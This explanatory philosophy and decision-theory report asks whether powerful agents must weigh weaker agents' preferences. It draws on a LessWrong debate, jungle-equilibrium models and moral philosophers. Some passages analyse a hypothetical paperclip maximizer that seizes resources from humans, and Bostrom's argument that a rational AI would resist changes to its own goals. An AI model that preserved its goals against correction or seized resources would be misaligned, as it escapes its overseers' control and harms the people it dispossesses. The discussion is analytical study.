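# Must Stronger Agents Respect the Preferences of Weaker Ones?

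## The question and the terms it uses

In decision theory, the study of how to choose well, an agent is anything that has preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a company, a state, an animal or perhaps a machine. Agents often want incompatible things, and some are far better than others at getting their way. A farmer, for example, decides nearly everything about a cow's life. The question is whether anything compels the stronger agent to give weight to what the weaker one wants. Kindness, law and habit often lead strong agents to do so, but it is hard to find something that would make any strong agent do so, whoever it is and whatever it wants.

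### The exchange of 2013

One version of the question came out of an argument about a hamburger example in *Decision Theory FAQ*, which crazy88 (2013) wrote with a co-author for LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning. *Decision Theory FAQ* explains how an ideal agent, one with perfect rationality and unlimited computing power, would choose. In the example, Jane must choose between hamburger and monkfish at a new restaurant without knowing how good the chef is. A good chef would make the monkfish excellent and a bad one would make it terrible, while the hamburger will be edible either way. The table of outcomes includes only outcomes for Jane, not for the cow.

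The philosopher David Pearce objected in the comments under the *Decision Theory FAQ*, and later reprinted them on his own site as *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). He wrote that Jane is irrational because she has discounted a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. In his view, rationality requires a "God's eye point-of-view" that gives impartial weight to every first-person perspective. Another commenter gave more or less the usual answer there, that rationality means getting what one wants or believing what is true, and that neither sense settles what one should want.

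A user called khafra took a different line. Persons can replicate and can enter into enforceable contracts, khafra argued, and agents with those abilities outcompete agents without them. An agent that weighed everyone's preferences equally would therefore lose out unless everybody else turned impartial at the same moment. Pearce replied that the subject was ideal agents, and that whether a self-centred conception of rationality would stand the test of time was speculative. At this point khafra proposed ranking agents by their ability to accomplish their goals, instead of by their rationality. An induction along that ranking led khafra to conclude that any agent's preferences come true only so far as they are compatible with the preferences of the agents above it. Pearce then seemed to have three positions open to him:

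- No ordering of agents by their ability to accomplish goals is possible.
- Rationality has a negligible effect on that ability.
- There is an "Omega-agent" above all others, and its goals include fulfilling the preferences of weaker agents.

Denying the ordering removes the induction's premise. Denying that rationality affects ability keeps Pearce's definition of rationality intact, but ideally rational and impartial agents might then be anywhere in the ordering, including at the bottom, where their impartiality protects nobody. Khafra accused Pearce of switching between these two positions and dismissed the Omega-agent as theism.

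Khafra then edited the comment to add a fourth option, and allowed that Pearce might hold it. On this option, being above some unspecified position in the ordering "necessarily entails preferring the preferences of weaker agents". This most naturally means that a sufficiently strong agent must prefer that weaker agents' preferences be satisfied, which this report calls the threshold claim. Khafra thought it obvious that not every agent has such a preference, and could see no mechanism that would force it on every agent above a certain rank. If Pearce held this position, khafra wrote, he needed to argue specifically for that mechanism.

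Pearce did not offer a mechanism. He answered that how an ideally rational agent should act is a separate issue from what mechanism could turn us into such agents. He invited khafra to imagine a decision theory FAQ for slaveowners, which could "pragmatically" leave out the preferences of slaves because slaves had no power to act on them. But khafra had been asking what connects a preference to the planning of the agent who is supposed to act on it, not how slaves could get free. Natural selection had made this connection in humans, khafra said, but a paperclip maximizer, the forum's stock example of an agent designed to want only paperclips, had no such mechanism by stipulation.

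### Three senses of "must"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "must", which the two men use in different senses. It can mean that reason requires something. For example, someone who accepts that all cows feel pain and that Daisy is a cow must accept that Daisy feels pain. He can refuse, but he would be making a mistake. Pearce uses "must" in this sense when he argues that Jane acts on an illusion that her own perspective is special, and that a better reasoner would correct for it.

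"Must" can also mean that incentives make an action advantageous. A shopkeeper must give correct change, because customers who catch her cheating will go elsewhere. If she cheats, she need not be making a logical error, and her goals stay the same. The "must" weakens or disappears if her circumstances change, for example if she moves her shop to a railway station where no customer ever comes back.

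Finally, "must" can describe what selection or design has produced. Human parents can hardly help caring about their children, because for a very long time those who did not care left fewer descendants. This necessity comes from the process that made the agent, so an agent with a different history may lack the trait completely, however clever it is. Khafra made the same point about slavery, conceding that a plantation owner who gave everyone on his plantation the same weight as himself might well end up with more of his own preferences fulfilled, but only because humans have a fairly strong drive to fulfil the preferences of other humans. This would not carry over to rational agents in general.

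When Khafra asks for a mechanism, the "must" in question is one of incentives, or of selection and design. This does not refute a claim about what reason requires, and Pearce was entitled to separate the two. But once they are separated, reason can require impartiality without making weaker agents any better off, because strong agents may simply be unreasonable.

### The ranking and its top

The question involves two kinds of ordering. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a preference is a relation between options, and an agent's preferences generate its preference ordering of those options. Jane, for example, prefers good monkfish to an edible hamburger, and the hamburger to going hungry. A *power ordering* ranks agents by their ability to get their way when their preferences conflict. If two brothers want different television channels and the elder always ends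 up with the remote control, the elder ranks higher. The condition about conflict makes this definition stricter than khafra's wording, because a hermit who wants only a daily walk accomplishes all his goals but might still lose every dispute.

A *top agent* is an agent that no other agent or combination of agents can overpower. A king who could defeat any one of his barons, but not all of them together, is not a top agent, even though he is the strongest agent in the kingdom. A top agent may still depend on others. For example, a ruler whom no alliance could depose may need people to grow his food.

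The *threshold claim* is that every agent above some rank in the power ordering must prefer that weaker agents' preferences be satisfied. In a world of a hundred agents with the threshold at rank ten, it would cover the nine strongest. Because khafra did not specify the rank, a defender shown a powerful but callous agent in the middle of the ordering can reply that the threshold is a little higher. That reply is not available for the strongest agent, which is above the threshold wherever it is set. One possible strongest agent with no regard for the weak would therefore refute the claim at every threshold, which is why the strongest agent matters so much to the question, even for readers who doubt that such an agent will ever exist.

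### Restraint and concern

Suppose two farmers both feed their cows well. The first does it because well-fed cows give more milk. He shows *restraint*, which means leaving weaker agents something they want because doing so serves one's own goals. The second does it for the cows' sake. She has *concern*, which means giving the satisfaction of weaker agents' preferences weight in one's own goals, whether or not doing so benefits one in other ways.

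Suppose that in a good year good feed leaves a profit of 60 and poor feed leaves 50. Both farmers buy good feed, so nobody could tell them apart. Then the price of milk falls, and good feed leaves 30 while poor feed leaves 40. The first farmer switches to poor feed. If the second farmer values her cows' being well fed as much as 15 units of profit, good feed is worth 45 to her against 40 for poor feed, so she keeps buying it. Her concern has limits, though, and if good feed left only 20, it would be worth 35 to her and she would switch too.

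The farmers differ in more than price. A cow presumably also prefers to keep her calf and to live on after her milk dries up. The first farmer has no reason to care about either preference, because neither is related to yield. Restraint covers only those preferences of the weak that it benefits the strong to satisfy, and only for as long as it does.

Read strictly, the threshold claim requires concern, not just restraint. In a loose sense the first farmer does prefer that his cows eat well, but a preference that depends on the price of milk is hardly something that his rank "necessarily entails". The claim does not require Pearce's impartiality, which is much more demanding: concern can have any weight above zero, while an impartial farmer would give a cow's preference the same weight as the farmer's own. Restraint does not satisfy the threshold claim, but the weaker party may still benefit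 greatly from it, since it gets fed either way.

### Terms for dealings between agents

Restraint depends on what pays, and what pays depends on what the other agents can do. Four more terms help to describe this.

An *external enforcer* is a third party that can punish either side of an agreement for breaking its terms, such as a court that can fine either a landlord or a tenant. khafra implicitly assumed something like this when speaking of enforceable contracts.

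An arrangement is *self-enforcing* when each party keeps to it because that is the party's best choice, given what the others do. If everyone else drives on the left, for example, a driver with no fear of the police would still do the same.

An agent's *security level* is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. To find it, take each action open to the agent, write down the worst payoff that action could lead to, and pick the best of these worst cases. In symbols, if u(a, b) is the agent's payoff when it does a and the others do b, its security level is

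max over a of (min over b of u(a, b)).

Jane's security level is an edible hamburger, since she can have that no matter what the chef is like, but that doesn't mean she should order it. The rule of always choosing the action with the best worst case is called maximin, and it can lead to silly choices. In an example from crazy88, one act pays either $1 or $10,001.01, while the other pays $1.01 for certain. The security level is $1.01, so maximin picks the certain payment, though most people would gladly risk the cent. The security level is still very useful for describing an agent's position, because it shows how badly the agent can fare if everyone else turns against it. For example, a worker with savings and a vegetable garden can refuse an offer that a worker with neither would have to take.

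A *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. With a discount factor of 0.9 and periods of a year, 100 units next year count for 90 now, and 100 the year after count for 81. An endless income of 100 a year, starting today, is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 to this agent. The same income is worth only 200 to a less patient agent with a discount factor of 0.5. A patient agent therefore has more to lose from spoiling a profitable relationship.

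### Why a guardian does not settle it

The Omega-agent is an all-powerful guardian at the top of the ordering whose goal is to look after the weak. It seems at first like the easiest solution, because every agent in between would have to behave. For those agents, the guardian is an external enforcer. The landlord treats the tenant decently because he fears what will happen otherwise. This is restraint, and it protects the tenant well while the guardian is watching.

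But the guardian is itself an agent above the threshold, so we still need to know what compels it to care about weaker agents. The story simply assumes that it is kind. An equally powerful guardian that valued cruelty or making paperclips would impose that goal on everyone below it just as effectively. Adding a second guardian above the first only raises the same question about the second. If a designer built the guardian to be kind, the design would explain its concern, but we would then have to ask what made the designer choose those goals and get them right. A benevolent agent at the top would therefore be very good for the weak, but its existence would not be evidence that strength brings benevolence.

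### Three tests for a mechanism

Many mechanisms might answer Khafra's challenge, including contracts, coalitions, and goals that already include other agents. Three questions apply to each: what does it assume, does it produce restraint or concern, and does it still bind the strongest agent?

The assumptions come first because a mechanism can assume what it is meant to establish, as the guardian does. The difference between restraint and concern determines how long the protection lasts and which preferences it covers. A mechanism that fails for the top agent cannot establish the threshold claim, though it may still do a lot of good among the agents below, where nearly all actual dealings take place.

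A farmer who feeds his cows for their milk is a simple test case. His good treatment of them amounts to restraint, and it holds only if yield depends on feeding and milk sells for a decent price. The same restraint binds a top agent only if it wants milk and can get it only from cows.

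## What follows from ranking agents by power

Khafra's induction starts at the bottom of the power ordering. If no agent holds a preference, it is satisfied only by chance. If only the weakest agent holds it, it is satisfied only where it is compatible with what the stronger agents want. The next agent up is in the same position with one fewer agent above it, and so on to the top.

Suppose we number the agents from strongest to weakest. Nobody can stop agent 1, so it gets the best outcome the world allows. Only agent 1 can stop agent 2, so agent 2 gets the best outcome compatible with agent 1's choice. Likewise, agent 11 must work around the choices of the first ten agents but can ignore everyone below it.

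Suppose five farmers live along a stream, the strongest furthest up, and each wants 10 litres a second. If the stream carries 60 litres a second, all five get their 10. If it carries 35, the first three get 10 each, the fourth gets 5 and the fifth gets nothing. The farmers' attitudes to each other are the same in both cases.

Under this ranking, therefore, the most that weak agents can get depends on what the strong happen to want. This does not refute the threshold claim, because the strong might want the weak to do well. But if the induction is sound, weak agents can rely only on the strong wanting this.

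### What the induction assumes

The induction works only if the world is closed, so that weaker agents cannot go somewhere the stronger ones will not follow. Agents must lose nothing by using their power, and they must use it whenever it would get them something. One ranking must also cover every dispute. Another commenter, Kawoomba, doubted all of this.

Kawoomba imagined two chipmunks in the same forest, one stronger than the other, each trying to keep all the seeds for himself. The stronger one may still be unable to stop his rival from gathering some. He presumably cannot be everywhere, and he gathers no seeds while he is chasing the other chipmunk. Kawoomba added that there had always been a frontier where weaker agents could find a niche out of reach of stronger ones.

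This is a good objection to the induction as a description of chipmunks or people. But the weaker chipmunk keeps his seeds because the forest is large and the stronger one's time is limited. If the stronger one leaves seeds alone because chasing takes more effort than they are worth, his restraint is minimal and will shrink as chasing gets easier. An agent that could watch the whole forest without effort would have no such reason to leave any. Kawoomba accepted that the bleak picture fits Clippy, the forum's nickname for the paperclip maximizer, which has a use for everything.

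Kawoomba's other example is about effort. Beau is more likely than Mordog the Terrible to get a certain girl's phone number if both want it equally. But Beau hardly cares, and Mordog listens to her for hours, so Mordog may well get it. A ranking by what agents could achieve if they tried their hardest does not predict who gets what. Still, the weaker agent wins here only because the stronger one makes little effort and the weaker one can beat him by trying a bit harder. A cow may want to live far more than the farmer wants to sell her, but she cannot make up the difference in power by trying harder.

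Kawoomba concluded that the ranking should be of pairs, each made up of an agent and one of its preferences. Khafra partly agreed. The argument was meant to work for a partial order, a ranking that leaves some agents unranked against each other. But khafra conceded that the ranking would need pairs if a preference means something as small as one more acorn or one phone number, rather than everything an agent wants.

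The concession makes the threshold claim harder to state. If one chipmunk wins every dispute over acorns and the other wins every dispute over burrows, neither ranks above the other, and "every agent above rank ten" may no longer refer to anyone. The idea of a top agent still makes sense, because an agent that nobody can overpower wins both kinds of dispute.

Kawoomba also pointed out that power relations change over time. Khafra replied that an agent considered over its whole existence has a single rank, even if nobody can be certain what it is until the end. This preserves the ranking but makes it hard to use.

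### Ranking power without knowing goals

Ranking by power has a further problem, even for a single agent choosing between two positions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, and asks whether it can predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown. He defines four ways of comparing positions by power, all of which leave some positions unranked. He then proves that no complete ranking can guarantee that such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position.

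The proof works for any number of outcomes above two. For example, an inn might choose the day's dinner by lottery from four dishes. In position A, a guest can remove one dish, and each of the others then has a 1/3 chance. In position B, she can give one dish a 1/2 chance, and each of the others then has a 1/6 chance. A guest who likes three dishes and hates the fourth will choose A, because she is certain to get a dish she likes, compared with a 5/6 chance in B. A guest who likes only one dish will choose B, where her chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

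Tarsney compares the options of a single agent, but the difficulty seems to carry over to comparisons between agents. If one guest is in position A and another in position B, it is hard to say who has more power without knowing what they like to eat.

This difficulty doesn't arise for someone with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever her goals, she could not do better in any other position. But she need not be a top agent. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would go along with any toppings another suggested. They all have absolute power at once, but only as long as they keep deferring. This is a good reason to define the power ordering by what happens when preferences conflict.

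### The jungle

Six years before the debate, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) published an exact model of much the same idea. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* takes the standard model of a market and replaces ownership with strength. It has a fixed stock of goods, w, and N agents, each with preferences over bundles of goods and a consumption set, X, containing the bundles it is able to consume. These sets are bounded because an agent can consume only so much.

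A strength relation ranks the agents from 1, the strongest, to N, without ties, and everyone knows the ranking. An agent can take anything a weaker agent has. A jungle equilibrium is an allocation of the goods in which no agent can get a bundle it prefers by adding the goods of one weaker agent, or the goods nobody holds, to its own and throwing away whatever it cannot use.

Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that they do not explain where strength comes from, and that they assume agents lose nothing by using it and cannot form coalitions. The assumption that agents lose nothing by using strength makes some sense, because an agent that is certain to lose has no reason to fight. In the textbook version in Richter and Rubinstein (2024), *No Prices No Games!*, the goods are houses, and the stronger agent turns up at the door and the weaker one moves out.

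To show that an equilibrium always exists, let the agents choose in order of strength. Agent 1 takes its favourite bundle from the whole stock, agent 2 takes its favourite from what remains, and so on. If z(i) is the bundle that agent i takes, then

z(i) = agent i's favourite bundle in X(i) that fits within w − z(1) − … − z(i−1).

Economists call this procedure serial dictatorship. Afterward, no agent wants to rob a weaker one, because everything the weaker agent holds was still available when the stronger one chose. This argument is khafra's induction applied to goods instead of preferences.

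If preferences and consumption sets are smooth enough, the only equilibrium is the outcome of agents choosing in order of strength. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) shows that other equilibria can exist without smoothness. For example, a strong agent with no shoes might live near two weaker agents, one with a left shoe and the other with a right. A single shoe is useless to the strong agent, so if it can rob only one agent at a time, it robs neither. If it can rob both at once, this exception disappears, and the equilibria are exactly the outcomes of choosing in order of strength.

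### Three houses

Suppose there are three agents and three houses, a, b and c, and each agent can occupy only one house.

| Agent | Order of preference | House it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | a, b, c | a, its first choice |
| 2 | a, c, b | c, its second choice |
| 3 (weakest) | c, a, b | b, its last choice |

Agent 1 takes a. Agent 2 wanted a too but takes c, which leaves agent 3 with b, the house it likes least. Agent 3 would do better with a higher rank. If it swapped ranks with agent 2, it would get c, and agent 2 would be left with b.

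The result is still efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that no other assignment would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Any other assignment hurts at least the strongest agent whose house changes. All the agents above this one keep their houses, so its new house was still available when it made its choice, and it chose one it liked more. Piccione and Rubinstein use the same idea to prove efficiency for goods that can be divided.

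Efficiency guarantees agent 3 very little. Suppose agent 1 moved to b, agent 2 to a and agent 3 to c. Agents 2 and 3 would get their first choices, and agent 1 would drop from its first choice to its second. This doesn't count as an efficiency improvement because agent 1 loses a little, though many people would call it an improvement.

Efficiency also does not determine who should be strong. Richter and Rubinstein prove that with strict preferences the jungle equilibrium is efficient for every power ordering, and that every efficient assignment of houses is the equilibrium for some ordering. The six rankings of the three agents here produce three different assignments, all efficient, and each agent gets house b in one of them.

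Efficiency also doesn't mean that goods go to the agents who value them most. Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026), in *The Market and the Jungle*, study a jungle where chance decides the hierarchy. They find that its allocations are efficient as long as no money changes hands, but that their total value may be smaller than in a market. Suppose a dose of medicine is worth 1 to a strong agent and 100 to a weak one. In the jungle the strong agent takes it, which is efficient because giving it up would make that agent worse off. In a market the weak agent could buy it for 50, if it had the money, and both would gain.

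Even efficiency can fail when the stronger agent is indifferent between outcomes. Houba and colleagues give an example that works like two left gloves and one right glove. The stronger agent wants only complete pairs, while the weaker agent can use a single glove. The stronger agent would neither gain nor lose by giving away the spare glove. It may keep the glove, since its place in the ranking gives it no motive to share.

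### When the strong always want more

In the jungle, weaker agents get only what stronger ones cannot consume. If consumption had no bounds and agents always wanted more, agent 1 would take everything. Piccione and Rubinstein think these bounds are realistic because people can physically consume only so much. They agree that the desire for wealth has no obvious limit, but attribute this to things like status and influence, which they leave out of the model.

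A bound helps the weak only if it is low enough. Richter and Rubinstein describe a pie from which each agent wants some ideal share. The strongest agents take their ideal shares while the pie lasts, the next agent gets what is left, and the rest get nothing, as with the farmers in the dry year.

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, adds a paperclip maximizer to the jungle model and assumes it is stronger than every human. The maximizer takes everything unless there is a limit beyond which more resources don't help it make paperclips, in which case it leaves the rest. Such a limit could exist because paperclips require particular metals, and a maximizer has no use for, say, wheat. But Gans points out that it could invest in technology for making paperclips out of other things, which would raise the limit, possibly until nothing is left for humans.

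Gans also drops the assumption that power is free, so the machine must spend resources to become strong enough to rob each additional human, starting with the weakest. If the next step would cost more than the next human owns, the machine stops. This protects the strongest humans, but the weakest are the first to lose what they have.

He also argues that the maximizer might never start gathering power. If it could gain power only by building a second machine devoted to gathering power, it would have to fear that this machine would rob it too, and so would not build it. That would be good for the humans, but the argument holds only if the maximizer is weak at first and has no other way to grow, so it does not apply to one that is already the most powerful agent.

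### When strength has limits

Kawoomba's proposal to rank pairs of agent and preference closely resembles a version of the jungle where each house has its own strength ranking of the agents. Richter and Rubinstein explain that an equilibrium still exists, but there may be more than one. Suppose agent 1 prefers house a and agent 2 prefers house b, but agent 2 would win a fight over a and agent 1 would win a fight over b. If each lives in their own favourite house, neither wants to move. If each lives in the other's favourite, both want to move but, although each has some power, neither can, because the occupant would win.

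Power can also be circular. In another of their examples, an agent wins a fight if it is better than its opponent in at least two of agility, speed and strength. Agent 1 beats agent 2 on agility and speed, agent 2 beats agent 3 on speed and strength, and agent 3 beats agent 1 on agility and strength. Khafra's induction then has no starting point, because no agent is the strongest or the weakest. If all three want the same house most, no assignment is stable, because one of the other two can always evict the occupant.

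Or the strong may be unable to seize everything. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, study two agents who trade after the stronger one has taken what it can. In their example, the weaker agent starts with all 4 units of each of two goods. If no trade followed, the stronger agent would seize 2 units of the first good and 2⅔ of the second, leaving the weaker one with 2 and 1⅓.

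But the stronger agent can do better if it can also dictate the terms of trade. It seizes only 1 unit of the first good and all 4 of the second. The weaker agent would much rather have a mixture, so the stronger one sells it ¾ of a unit of the second good for 2¼ units of the first. The weaker agent ends up with ¾ of a unit of each. The limit on seizure gives the weaker agent a security level above zero, but the chance to trade leaves it worse off than seizure alone would have. If the weaker agent could dictate the terms instead, it would get the gains from trade.

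### When everyone gets a first choice

Suppose agent 1 in the three-house example now likes b best and a second best, while the other two agents' preferences stay the same. Agent 1 takes b, agent 2 takes a and agent 3 takes c, so all three get their first choice. In the original example, this assignment was not an improvement because it made agent 1 worse off. Agent 3 now gets its best house instead of its worst, even though it is no stronger and neither of the other agents cares about it.

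Richter and Rubinstein build this lack of concern into the model by giving each agent preferences only about its own house. This excludes spite as well as kindness. If agent 1 cared where the others lived, it might evict agent 3 from c out of spite. When agents have preferences about each other's houses, there may be no equilibrium.

Satisfied preferences are not evidence that a stronger agent respects weaker ones. Agent 1 might live in b because it likes b best, or it might like a best but kindly leave it for agent 2 so that agent 3 can have c. The three agents would live in the same houses either way. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would have to wait for agent 1's preferences to change. If agent 1 was in b only because it liked b best, then once it came to prefer a, it would evict agent 2, who would evict agent 3, and agent 3 would be back in b.

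## Whether rationality alone requires impartial regard

In the jungle, agent 1 takes the house it likes best, which is not a mistake in the model or under standard decision theory. Standard decision theory requires only accurate beliefs and good means to one's ends. Pearce and several philosophers have argued that this definition of rationality leaves too much out, and that an agent who reasoned properly would have to give weight to what other agents want. If they are right, agent 1 may be making an error when it evicts a neighbour, even though nobody can punish it.

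### Pearce's argument from accurate representation

Pearce's argument against Jane, who chose the hamburger, has four steps:

1. An ideally rational agent represents the world accurately.
2. Other subjects' experiences and preferences are part of the world.
3. An agent that gives its own preferences extra weight because they are its own represents the world inaccurately.
4. An ideally rational agent therefore gives equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them.

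One might object to step 1 that an agent needs to know only what bears on its choice. A chess player, for example, doesn't need to know how her opponent feels about his mother. Pearce can answer that the ideal agent in the *Decision Theory FAQ* has unlimited computing power, so it has no reason to leave anything out.

Jane cannot feel what the cow feels, which is a problem for step 2. Pearce thinks this helps his case, because it is a limitation of Jane's and not a fact about the cow. He agreed with a commenter who compared a human's idea of an animal's pain to a heavily compressed file that has lost most of its detail.

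Comparing the strength of two agents' preferences also requires a common scale. Utilities are numbers that represent one agent's preferences, and Jane's would represent hers equally well if they were all multiplied by a thousand. Decision theory alone therefore cannot establish that the cow wants to live more than Jane wants a hamburger. But Pearce can appeal to something outside the theory, such as the intensity of the experiences, and few people would doubt that the cow's are more intense here.

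Most of his critics objected to step 3. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, replied that a paperclip maximizer could understand a person's mind perfectly, including why certain things matter so much to that person, and still not care. It would have an accurate belief about a preference it did not share. Another commenter imagined a "Cow Satan" who has studied slaughter for centuries, experienced it in simulation, and understands the cow's preference better than any cow, but gives that preference zero weight.

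Pearce answered that Cow Satan is impossible, just as an invisible unicorn of a definite colour is. His model was mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else touched feel the touch on their own bodies. Two people with the condition would be very unlikely to have a fist fight, because each would feel the blows they landed on the other. Pearce thought that an agent with complete knowledge of other minds would be just as reluctant to hurt anyone.

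This reply depends on what complete knowledge includes. If it includes being moved by the cow's terror as one is by one's own, Cow Satan is impossible, but only because Pearce has defined knowledge to include concern. If it includes only true beliefs about the terror, however detailed, Cow Satan can have them all. Feeling the terror would not be enough either. A farmer with mirror-touch synaesthesia would want the feeling to stop, but he could look away or slaughter the cow in her sleep. His aversion to the feeling might restrain him, but it would not make him respect the cow's wish to go on living.

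Pearce's example of two slaveholders runs into the same difficulty. Jill and Jane both want a comfortable life, and neither believes in moral facts. Both know that their slaves want freedom more than they themselves want comfort, though each woman can feel only her own desire. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane lets her own weaker preference override their stronger one. Pearce asks which of them is the ideally rational agent. But both women would rank all these preferences by strength in the same order. Jane has no false belief about her slaves, so Pearce needs the further claim that a fuller kind of knowledge would change what she does.

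khafra called the question misleading, since human readers side with Jill out of a regard for equality that an equally clever agent might lack.

Pearce's kind of impartiality might not even protect the weak. He granted that if a shortage of paperclips caused a machine superhuman anguish, the machine would be entitled to put its anguish before human despair. If that anguish were a million times as intense as one person's despair, anyone who weighed feelings impartially by their intensity would have to side with the machine against a whole town.

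### Robbing one's own pension

A commenter said that an agent who privileges his own interests is at most a bastard, not irrational. Pearce responded by asking about someone who steals from his own pension fund, which most people would call irrational. Jill at thirty cannot feel the wants of Jill at seventy, just as she cannot feel her slaves' wants. Pearce argued that if she should correct for this blindness toward her older self, she should also correct for it toward her slaves.

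khafra replied that the verdict depends on where we draw the boundaries of an agent. If each moment of a life is a separate agent, the man who robs his own pension is a bastard. If all sentient beings form one agent, somebody who robs other people's pensions is merely stupid or weak-willed. khafra defended the ordinary boundary around a person by pointing again to replication and enforceable contracts. That may explain why we count by persons, but it does not explain why Jill should care about her old age, since she has no contract with her older self.

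The comparison goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considers an egoist who asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. One can also ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in the future. But Sidgwick thought the distinction between persons was real and fundamental, and he did not conclude that egoism is irrational. He ended with two principles of reason, self-interest and universal benevolence, which he could not fully reconcile.

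Thomas Nagel developed the comparison between times and people into a full argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Someone who will need to speak Italian in six weeks has a reason to study it now, because she regards the present as just one time among others. If she also regards herself as just one person among others who are equally real, Nagel argued, then their needs give her reasons too. Otherwise she is a solipsist in practice, since she believes that other people exist but cannot apply to them the judgements she makes about herself.

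Nagel later gave up part of this view. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he accepted that some reasons apply only to the person whose projects create them. My wish to climb a mountain gives me a reason to train but may give you no reason to help. He still thought that severe pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. This would cover much of what happens to the cow, but far from everything weaker agents want.

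Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a purely self-interested man can be accused of inconsistency from two sides, because he treats all times in his life alike but not all people. Someone who is impartial about both can make this accusation, as Pearce does. So can someone who cares only about what she wants now, who will ask why the man ignores the difference between times but not between people. Parfit thought this was a serious problem for the self-interest theory. But it only partly supports Pearce, because Jill can also become consistent by ceasing to care about her pension.

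Jill at thirty has about as much power over Jill at seventy as one agent can have over another. She can spend all her money, and her older self cannot sue her, leave her or take revenge. Many people save for old age anyway, presumably because they care what happens to their older selves. Some thirty-year-olds do not care, and having this power does not make them care.

### Nobody is objectively special

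Another commenter, who thought khafra had missed an option, argued that preferring rationality means preferring objectivity, and that an objective agent will realise it is not objectively more important than other agents. The commenter called the argument Kantian and applied it to Clippy, the paperclip maximizer.

The argument begins with the premise that Clippy has to be rational to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody disputed this, provided that rationality means planning well. The next premise is that Clippy must therefore care about rationality. The critics answered that Clippy need care about it only as a means, just as a carpenter keeps his saw sharp to cut wood and throws it away when he gets a better one. The commenter replied that Clippy has to care about rationality either way. But if Clippy cares about rationality only for the sake of paperclips, it has no reason to follow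 it when doing so leads to fewer paperclips.

The commenter then shifted the argument from caring about rationality to caring about objectivity. When a critic asked what objectivity meant, the commenter defined it as basing beliefs on evidence instead of on what one would like to be true. Clippy can accept that standard and will count its paperclips honestly, because an agent that overestimates its stock will make too few.

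The last premise is that nothing is objectively special about Clippy or paperclips. Clippy can accept this too. Paperclips are special to Clippy and not to the commenter, but these facts don't conflict, just as two people don't contradict each other when one says "my birthday is today" and the other says "mine is in May". Clippy would be mistaken if it believed that paperclips mattered to everybody, but its planning relies on its own desire for paperclips, not on that belief.

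Unlike Jane, Clippy does not privilege itself. If it were the last piece of metal in the universe, it would presumably turn itself into paperclips. It gives no intrinsic weight to any agent's welfare, including its own. This is a kind of impartiality, so an argument that nobody is special cannot by itself show that everybody's preferences should have equal weight above zero.

Bernard Williams explained in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) why moving from objective belief to impartial action is harder than it looks. When I ask what I should believe about a mountain's height, I am asking how high the mountain is, and the answer is the same for anyone. But when I ask what I should do, I am asking about my own action, and even if I stand back from my desires to examine them, I am still the person who has them.

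*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a reason to expect that a rational Clippy would keep its blind instinct, rather than outgrow it as the commenter suggested it might. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it usually has a reason to prevent changes to them. Clippy would expect fewer paperclips if it learned to love cows. There are exceptions, such as an agent that already wants to become compassionate, but Clippy has no such goal.

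The commenter also argued that Clippy would stay inefficient and harmless because it could not predict which improvements to itself would disturb its goal. This may be a problem for a weak agent that has to rewrite itself to become strong. It does not apply to an agent that is strong from the start, or to one that would accept a small risk of changing its goal to make many more paperclips.

The agent's strength matters more directly to Kant's own argument. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a prosperous man who sees others in hardship and wonders what it has to do with him. Kant thought this man could not will that everyone be indifferent, because he might one day need help himself. Sidgwick objected that a strong man might weigh the chances of life and decide he had more to gain if everyone were selfish. The strongest agent would have even less reason to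 worry about needing charity.

### Gewirth's argument from agency

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive respect for others from the fact that even a selfish agent cannot avoid acting for a purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that an agent must regard its purpose as good, but only in the sense that it is worth achieving by the agent's own standards. A burglar, for example, regards breaking into a house as good in this sense.

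Every purpose requires two things. Freedom is the ability to control one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Well-being consists of the abilities and resources needed for success. It includes basics like life, health and food, protection from losses such as theft, and things that extend what one can do, like education and income. From the agent's own point of view, the argument then goes as follows:

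1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other persons should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency holds that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect, as well as its own. Agents must not harm others, and must also help them when they cannot secure these goods for themselves and helping requires no comparable sacrifice. A strong agent with a full granary would have to feed a starving neighbour. It would not have to give the neighbour's taste in houses the same weight as its own, so Gewirth's principle is less demanding than Pearce's impartiality. The principle may also leave out the cow, since it is doubtful whether she makes the informed choices that Gewirth's definition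 of freedom requires.

Step 1 is fairly secure. Gewirth can point out that even someone who plans to die for a cause needs her freedom until she has done so. The step also holds for Clippy, which will make few paperclips if someone confines it. Step 2 is also acceptable if "must" means that the agent cannot succeed without these goods.

The difficulty is in step 3. Suppose the burglar says that he must have the alarm switched off. This is true, since he cannot rob the house otherwise. But it does not follow that the householder ought to switch it off. The burglar can regard her as an obstacle without thinking that she is doing anything wrong.

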